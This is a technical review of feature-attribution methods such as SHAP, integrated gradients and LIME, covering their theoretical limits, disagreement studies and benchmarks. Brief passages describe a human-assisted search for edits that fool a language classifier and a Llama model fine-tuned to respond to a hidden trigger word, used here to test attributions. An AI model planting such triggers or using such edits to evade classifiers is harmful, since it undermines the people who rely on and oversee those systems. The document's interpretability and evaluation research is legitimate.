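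*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Eric Günther and colleagues, examines which limits are enough to make an explanation informative. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the original prediction alone would allow.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Functions with bounded slopes; all polynomials | Functions whose slopes are bounded and also change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
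| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |

The result for trees holds because SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x$. A very deep tree can put a tiny box around each of a thousand other data points and return any value there without changing the SHAP values at $x$. A shallow tree doesn't have enough leaves to do this.

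The same argument covers additive models built from deep trees, even though the SHAP value of a feature in an additive model is exactly that feature's own function minus the function's average. The user learns the correct contribution at $x$ but still can't conclude anything about other inputs. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

This standard is strict because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. A user who accepts probable conclusions may learn more from many explanations, a case Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They also treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, so an explanation that meets it can still be useless in practice.

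Attributions can mislead even when the model is smooth. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports misleading SHAP scores for continuous models whose outputs change at a limited rate, and cites work that extends the finding to differentiable models.

### Blindness to prediction errors

Suppose a model predicts that a house will sell for 500,000 dollars. If it sells for 400,000 the prediction was too high, and if it sells for 600,000 the prediction was too low. One might hope to find the cause by explaining the error $f(x)-y$ instead of the prediction, where $y$ is the actual price. Idé and Abe prove that the attributions stay the same:

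- For IG, subtracting the constant $y$ doesn't change any slope, so every integral is the same. Averaging over baselines gives the same result for expected IG.
- For Shapley values, $v(S)$ falls by $y$ for every set $S$. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two such values, so $y$ cancels.
- For LIME, the constant of the fitted linear function falls by $y$ and the other coefficients stay the same. A penalty on those coefficients makes no difference, because it doesn't apply to the constant.

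None of these methods uses the actual outcome when explaining a prediction. The attributions for a predicted house price are therefore the same whether the house sold for 400,000 or 600,000 dollars, and they cannot explain why the prediction was wrong.

The proof covers only the signed error. Attributions of the squared error do depend on $y$. For $f=2x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the prediction is 3. The Shapley values of the squared error are $(2,1)$ if the true outcome is 1, and $(-14,-7)$ if it is 5. The features increase the error relative to the baseline in the first case and reduce it in the second. LossSHAP, one of the removal-based methods, explains a model's loss in this way. It still compares the error with a reference, so a feature can get credit for reducing a large baseline error even though the prediction remains poor.

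Idé and Abe propose likelihood compensation instead, which measures how far each feature would have to move for the model to predict the observed outcome. It looks for the shift $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{\big(y-f(x+\delta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the model's typical squared error, and the two penalties keep the shift small and limit it to a few features. The score of feature $i$ is $\delta_i$. For example, the curve $f(x)=2\cos(\pi x)$ predicts 0 at $x=0.5$. If the observed outcome is 1, the nearest point where $f(x)=1$ is $x=1/3$, so the score without penalties is $-1/6$. If the outcome is $-1$, the score is $+1/6$. IG gives the same number for both outcomes.

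One test of the method used an office building in India, where a commercial model predicted hourly energy use from 12 weather and time variables. The predictions were far off on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Around 19 October, a Thursday, the method highlighted the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, which meant that energy use looked like a weekend's. Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, and the model had no holiday calendar. LIME showed little more than the weekly pattern. The method's scores didn't identify the cause directly, since no feature recorded holidays, but they gave the staff a strong hint.

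The methods that ignore the error are still of some use for this task. Idé and Abe took the five worst outliers from each of three public datasets and compared the top quarter of features under each method with those under likelihood compensation. The average overlap was between 0.60 and 1.00 for LIME, IG, expected IG and Shapley values. Average sign agreement was lower, between 0.48 and 0.86. It makes sense that the same features tend to matter, because a small shift in a feature with a steep slope can correct a large error. The direction of that correction depends on $y$, so the signs can still differ.

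### What one number per feature leaves out

An attribution can also fail to show how features work together. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. Each feature's Shapley value is then $f(x)/d$, whatever the feature's own value.

At $(10,\,0.1,\,1)$, for example, the product is 1 and every feature gets 1/3. Yet adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second or third raises it to 11 or 2, respectively. The equal shares are correct in the sense that the output requires all three features, but a user can't tell from them that the features are multiplied, or which one would be most useful to change.

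Interaction indices such as Faith-Shap preserve some of this information by assigning separate scores to pairs or larger groups of features, but this makes the explanation longer. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and few people want to read that many numbers about one prediction.

A nonzero attribution also doesn't show that a feature is associated with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor reads 7, made up of a signal of 5 and background noise of 2, and a second sensor reads only the noise, 2. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first and returns 5. With a zero baseline the attributions are $(7,-2)$, although the second reading has no connection with the signal. Statisticians call such a reading a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and IG among the methods that give these variables nonzero importance. The attributions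 correctly show that the model uses the second reading, but if the model were predicting a disease, a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the second measurement was associated with it.

### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't suit the purposes people have in asking for explanations. One purpose is to understand why something happened when they expected something else. Drawing on social science research, the paper describes such explanations as contrasts that answer "why P rather than Q?" SHAP compares the prediction with the average prediction, which may not be what anyone expected. For example, if a model gives every applicant either 0 or 1 and the average is 0.3, no applicant could have received the average.

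People also prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues take an example from this literature in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people cite the temperature as the cause, because the wings would have grown with only one of the mutations but not at the wrong temperature. Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values split the credit among all three causes. The split is less damaging than it sounds, because the temperature still gets the most credit. If the output is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

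Their argument about advice is stronger. Let the score be $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. A person with $x=1$ has the highest possible score, 2, and the Shapley value of $x$ is also 2. Seeing a large positive value for an above-average $x$, this person might try to increase $x$ further, but any change would lower the score.

Even a method designed to give advice can mislead some users if its attributions change gradually with the input. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose value for some feature is below 2 or above 4. An applicant at 2.9 should reduce the value and one at 3.1 should increase it, so useful attributions for these two nearly identical applicants need opposite signs. Attributions that change gradually must pass through zero between them, which would wrongly suggest to an applicant at that point that the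 feature doesn't matter.

The third purpose is to judge whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP software but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In fieldwork by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson, business managers considered a model useful because the features with large weights matched their intuitions. Hilde Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Better training might reduce the misunderstandings, but a feature's contribution still wouldn't measure whether a prediction is correct.

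More fundamentally, an attribution describes the model's behaviour only on an input the user already has. An engineer worried about rare failures needs to find inputs that nobody has tried, and knowing which words or pixels mattered in an ordinary case helps little with unusual ones. The engineer can also learn much of what an attribution shows by running the model on a test set and looking for features that correlate with particular outputs, so attributions have to offer more than that to justify the extra step.

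### The case for using them

Attributions sometimes help people find new failures in a model. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used word-level attributions to show people which edits to a text were likely to fool a language classifier. The search took a lot of human work and stayed close to existing examples, but the attributions helped people find failures on inputs that nobody had tried.

An attribution can also prove some things about a model. Suppose a feature is higher in the input than in the baseline. If its Baseline Shapley attribution is negative, at least one of its marginal contributions is negative, so raising the feature lowers the output somewhere in the box between baseline and input. If its IG attribution is negative, the model's slope in that feature is negative somewhere on the line from baseline to input. If a lender has promised that a higher income never hurts an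 applicant, either result for income proves the promise false. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the promise covers the whole region, not just the neighbourhood of the input. A positive attribution doesn't prove the promise true, and $f_B$ is a counterexample.

Attributions are easiest to defend as a source of hypotheses. Günther and colleagues accept them as a heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* reports the argument that SHAP has contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business. Such discoveries show that attributions can suggest good ideas, but not how often their suggestions are wrong.

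*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* illustrates this exploratory use. It compares two neural networks that predict how people choose between gambles and were trained on different datasets, one with more than 13,000 gambles. The researchers applied SHAP to the difference between the networks' outputs and looked for patterns in the features that contributed to it. By linearity, these SHAP values equal the difference between the two networks' separate attributions if both use the same reference data. Any pattern is a guess about how the datasets differ, which researchers can check against the choices people made.

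## How far the methods agree on trained models

According to the theorems, Shapley values and IG should nearly match on a model that is close to linear or quadratic if they use the same reference. They should diverge when the model contains more complicated interactions or when the references differ. Slopes should rank features differently from contributions even on a linear model. Experiments on trained models mostly support these predictions, but many change several settings at once, and some of the reported differences come from sampling error.

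### Shapley values and IG with a shared reference

Idé and Abe tested their second-order theorem on outliers (cases where the prediction was far from the actual value) in three public datasets. They trained a random forest on Boston house prices, gradient-boosted trees on California house prices and a small neural network on diabetes progression. For one Boston district, they drew ten samples of 100 rows from the training data and computed expected IG and Shapley values from each sample. The two methods give similar scores in the plots.

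They call this an empirical confirmation of the theorem, but they judged the match by eye. Their agreement scores compare each method with likelihood compensation, their own method, and never compare expected IG with Shapley values directly. These are the average rank correlations with likelihood compensation, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation:

| | Boston | California | Diabetes |
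|---|---|---|---|
| Expected IG | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Shapley values | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| IG from one baseline | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The first two rows are close, which is consistent with the two methods nearly matching but doesn't prove it, because two quite different lists can be equally far from a third. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the forest or the boosted trees, because they have no useful gradients. Idé and Abe estimated slopes for them by moving one feature at a time by random amounts, typically about one standard deviation in the Boston experiment.

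For the same Boston district, the attribution to the number of rooms depended on the baseline. IG gave it a large attribution when the mean of the data was the single baseline, but expected IG and Shapley values, which used baselines drawn from the data, gave it almost none. The district's number of rooms was close to average, so some baselines lay above it and some below, and their contributions largely cancelled. LIME, which Idé and Abe used in its continuous form, also gave the number of rooms a large score, because predicted prices rise steeply with it. On the diabetes outlier, the results of all four methods looked similar.

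Chen compared IG and Baseline Shapley, using a baseline of zero for both, on a credit-scoring network with nine features and ten hidden neurons. For the applicant he examined, the two gave broadly similar attributions. He then added one more payment 30 to 59 days late. The predicted probability of default should have risen, but a flaw in the network made it fall by 0.015. IG's attribution for that feature also fell, while Baseline Shapley's rose. Baseline Shapley also counts the late payment's effect when some of the applicant's other features are set to zero, and in those cases the payment must have raised the predicted risk by enough to outweigh the fall. So two methods can give similar attributions for one input, yet those attributions can move in opposite directions after a small change to it.

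*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares SHAP, IG and gradient times input on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal features. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features, to split one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features. The probes used these features to predict whether a film review was positive. On a linear probe, the three methods gave identical results, which follows from the algebra. On a probe with one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 116 input features, the rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. IG and gradient times input agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with SHAP.

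Factors other than the hidden layer could also have contributed to this drop. SHAP averaged over 100 background sentences, while IG used the mean of those sentences as a single baseline, and the two references can give different attributions even on a quadratic model. Xie and Al-Moubayed also computed SHAP with the library's Deep SHAP algorithm, which doesn't generally return exact Shapley values.

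### The disagreement study

Much of the research on conflicting explanations goes back to Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The 24 who thought that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

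Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these habits. Four of them are the share of top features that appear on both methods' lists, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that match in both rank and sign. The other two are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

They applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, IG, gradient times input, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad:

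| Data | Features | Model | Samples for LIME | Samples for Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, records of criminal defendants | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, two tree ensembles | 3,000 | 128 |
| German Credit, loan applicants | 20 | The same four types | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| AG News, sentences from news articles | Words | LSTM, a recurrent network | 500 | 500 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | Pixels or segments | ResNet-18 | 100 | 100 |

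On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, on every measure and for every model with gradients. Every pair that combined one of the first two methods with one of the last two disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues describe this as a dichotomy among gradient-based methods without giving a reason, but it matches the difference between the first two methods, which return slopes, and the last two, which return contributions.

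Feature rankings can differ even for a model as simple as logistic regression. Its output is a sigmoid of a linear function, so the plain gradient ranks features by $|w_i|$ and IG ranks them by $|w_i(x_i-x'_i)|$, as in the earlier investment example. More computation will not remove this difference.

On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so they tended to rank the features in opposite orders for those defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

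Agreement on the photographs ranged from very close to almost none. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored segments of an image, and shared 95% of their top segments. IG and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. The segments came from hand-drawn outlines of whole objects, so a photograph usually has only a few, which makes it easier for two rankings to match. The pixel comparison used the finest possible scale and compared different quantities, since IG measures each pixel's contribution to the output and SmoothGrad measures the output's slope.

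Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression, and it was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so each method makes different errors. Interactions between features could also explain the disagreement, because they make the methods' exact values differ even when no method makes an error. The number of features also matters, because two lists of German Credit's 20 features are less likely to match position by position than two lists of COMPAS's seven.

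Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, and cite the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods. That theorem limits what a user can infer about the model from one method's attributions. It would still hold if every method returned the same numbers, so it can't explain why the methods differ.

### What practitioners do about conflicts

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, using for each pair of methods the defendant on whom the two had the highest rank correlation. In 68% of their answers, participants still judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad found some agreement, and everyone who compared the plain gradient with IG found disagreement.

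When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of its comparisons and gradient times input in only 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and about a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Few of the reasons concerned what the methods compute. One participant did say, as the theory supports, that the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline or a description of the model's behaviour near the input.

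Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm or good documentation. Five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's often-quoted 86% who decide arbitrarily or don't know what to do are therefore 12 of these 14 people.

### Tabular benchmarks with known answers

Agreement between methods can't show which of them is right, so some researchers build tasks where they know which features matter. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained neural networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of the first five features. The sparse task uses sines, cosines, squares and a product, and the interaction task uses mostly products. Katakam used Deep SHAP with 200 background rows, IG with 50 steps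 from the mean of the training data, and LIME with 1,000 samples.

The table gives the average rank correlation with the known answer. The last column isn't in the paper. It is roughly the highest score a method can reach, because the answer gives all irrelevant features a tied score of zero, while a real method gives them slightly different scores and so loses points for breaking the tie:

| Task | SHAP | IG | LIME | Highest possible |
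|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Sparse | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 to 0.62, depending on the class |
| Interaction | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.62 to 0.70, depending on the class |

SHAP's 0.51 on the sparse task is therefore much better than it looks. Of the three methods, LIME ranked first when the task was linear and last when it was not. On the sparse task, LIME gave 62% of its total attribution to features that play no role, compared with 41% for SHAP and 45% for IG. Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient to remove noise, had the best rank correlation on all three tasks.

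One weakness of the answer key is that it multiplies the slope of the true score by the feature's distance from its mean, which is gradient times input. Suppose the score is $x_2x_3+x_4$, all three features equal 1, and their means are 0. The key gives each feature a third of the credit. Baseline Shapley and IG both give 1/4 to $x_2$, 1/4 to $x_3$ and 1/2 to $x_4$, so the benchmark would penalize exact values of either method.

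Second, the key describes the formula that generated the data, while the methods explain the network. A classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between its class scores, so the network can either raise the score of class 1 when $x_4$ is high or lower the scores of the other two classes by the same amount, and the predictions will be identical. In the second case $x_4$ affects the network's score for class 0, but the key marks it as having no effect on that score.

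The key's form doesn't explain the whole ranking, because gradient times input has the same form, yet its rank correlation was no higher than IG's on any task. The network's slope at a single point is probably a poor approximation of the true slope. SHAP may have done better because it compares the input with many background rows, which averages out some of that error.

Katakam used two real datasets, about income and credit card defaults, and removed the features each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. The methods' scores differed by less than 3%. This test averages attribution sizes over the whole dataset before ranking the features, so it can miss large disagreements about individual people. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found that the data mattered more than the method. On its rank-based measure of faithfulness, SHAP scored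 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of California house prices, compared with 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the mismatch between formula and network by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they know exactly what it computes. They took the answers mostly from resetting inputs to a baseline of zero. The table shows the mean squared error for four of these networks, with LIME run without a penalty:

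| Behaviour of the network | IG | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A category changes a feature's weight | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| Logical AND of the features | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |

All methods are right about the weighted sum, as the theory predicts. The other rows involve interactions, so an error there can also mean that the method divides an interaction differently from the key.

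IG's error on the cancelling features fell from 0.175 to 0.060 when Lee and colleagues replaced the handmade network with a trained one. They attribute the larger error to the handmade network's zero gradients. IG depends only on the function a network computes, so the two networks must compute different values somewhere between the baseline and the input, even though they were built for the same task.

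### A language model with a trigger word

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Llama with one billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger word. A good explanation of that response should put all the credit on the trigger. With a blank space as the baseline, the methods gave it these shares on average:

| Method | Model that responds reliably | Model that responds less reliably |
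|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of single tokens | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| IG | 0.04 | −0.01 |

In the second column, even occlusion gives the trigger a share of only 8%, so the answer key is probably wrong about how the less reliable model behaves. The first column is more useful. Occlusion removes the other words only while the trigger is present, when they make no difference. Shapley values also count the other words' effect when the trigger is absent, and there they can change how likely the response is. So Shapley sampling can be correct in giving the trigger a share below 100%.

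IG scored low for a different reason. Its straight path runs through points between the numerical representations of a blank and a word, and no text corresponds to those points. Lee and colleagues suggest that this makes a straight path unsuitable for language models. IG's share also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

### Telling definitions apart from sampling error

Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so with the same baseline and enough queries they must agree. In the trigger test, Kernel SHAP gave the word 14% of the credit and Shapley sampling gave it 67%. In the AND test, their errors were 0.355 and 0.010, respectively. Estimation error must account for most of these gaps. The AND network has ten features, so 1,024 queries would have given its exact Shapley values. A reader who saw only the Kernel SHAP column might wrongly conclude that Shapley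 values are poorly suited to logical functions, because the column doesn't separate estimation error from the values themselves.

Another way to isolate sampling error is to compare a method with itself. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) did this for LIME and a SHAP-type method called S1-SHAP, on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. It ranked the words of ten inputs using 1,024 masks, then repeated the ranking with three smaller sets of masks. As the number of masks in these smaller sets grew, the rank correlation with the 1,024-mask ranking rose from 0.62 to 0.73 and then 0.79 for LIME, and from 0.65 to 0.79 and then 0.86 for S1-SHAP. For inputs with more than ten words, 1,024 masks are only a sample of the possible masks, so the true errors may be larger.

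A rank correlation of 0.6 between two methods is therefore hard to interpret if both used few queries, because two runs of LIME can differ that much. Krishna and colleagues avoided this problem on COMPAS. The dataset has seven features, so there are only 128 masks, and Kernel SHAP used all of them, which made its Shapley values exact. They also increased the samples for the other methods until the results barely changed. The disagreement on COMPAS must therefore come from what the methods compute. The paper gives the sample sizes but not the baselines, so it is less clear which part of the definition is responsible.

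Katakam's benchmark can't separate the two causes. Deep SHAP's error comes from how it passes contributions through the layers, and adding background rows doesn't remove it.

Attributions also vary with the choice of reference data. When Idé and Abe repeated their Boston calculation with ten different samples of 100 rows, the attributions for the number of rooms had a standard deviation larger than the attribution itself. Increasing the sample size to 200 didn't change this. It happened with both expected IG and Shapley values, so two analysts who correctly use the same method on the same model could report opposite signs.

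### Whether agreement is a good sign

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether methods that agree also identify the features that affect the model's output. They strengthened each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". For the probe with a hidden layer, the rank correlation between the size of the attributions and the size of this change was 0.28 for both SHAP and IG, and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of the three methods predicted the direction of the change. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace testing what a feature does.

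The result is weak partly because the attributions explain the probe, while the test measures GPT-2, which may use the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to learn about the language model.

They also averaged each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 sentences. On the linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets come from the same pool, so the difference is mostly due to chance and its sign is close to random. This would explain why the averaged attributions had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effect, compared with 0.41 for the probe's raw weights. Attributions for individual sentences predicted direction better than the averages did.

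*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes controlling disagreement between explanations while training the model, instead of choosing between them afterwards. In theory, training could do this by making the model closer to linear, which would leave methods that measure contributions from the same reference less room to differ.
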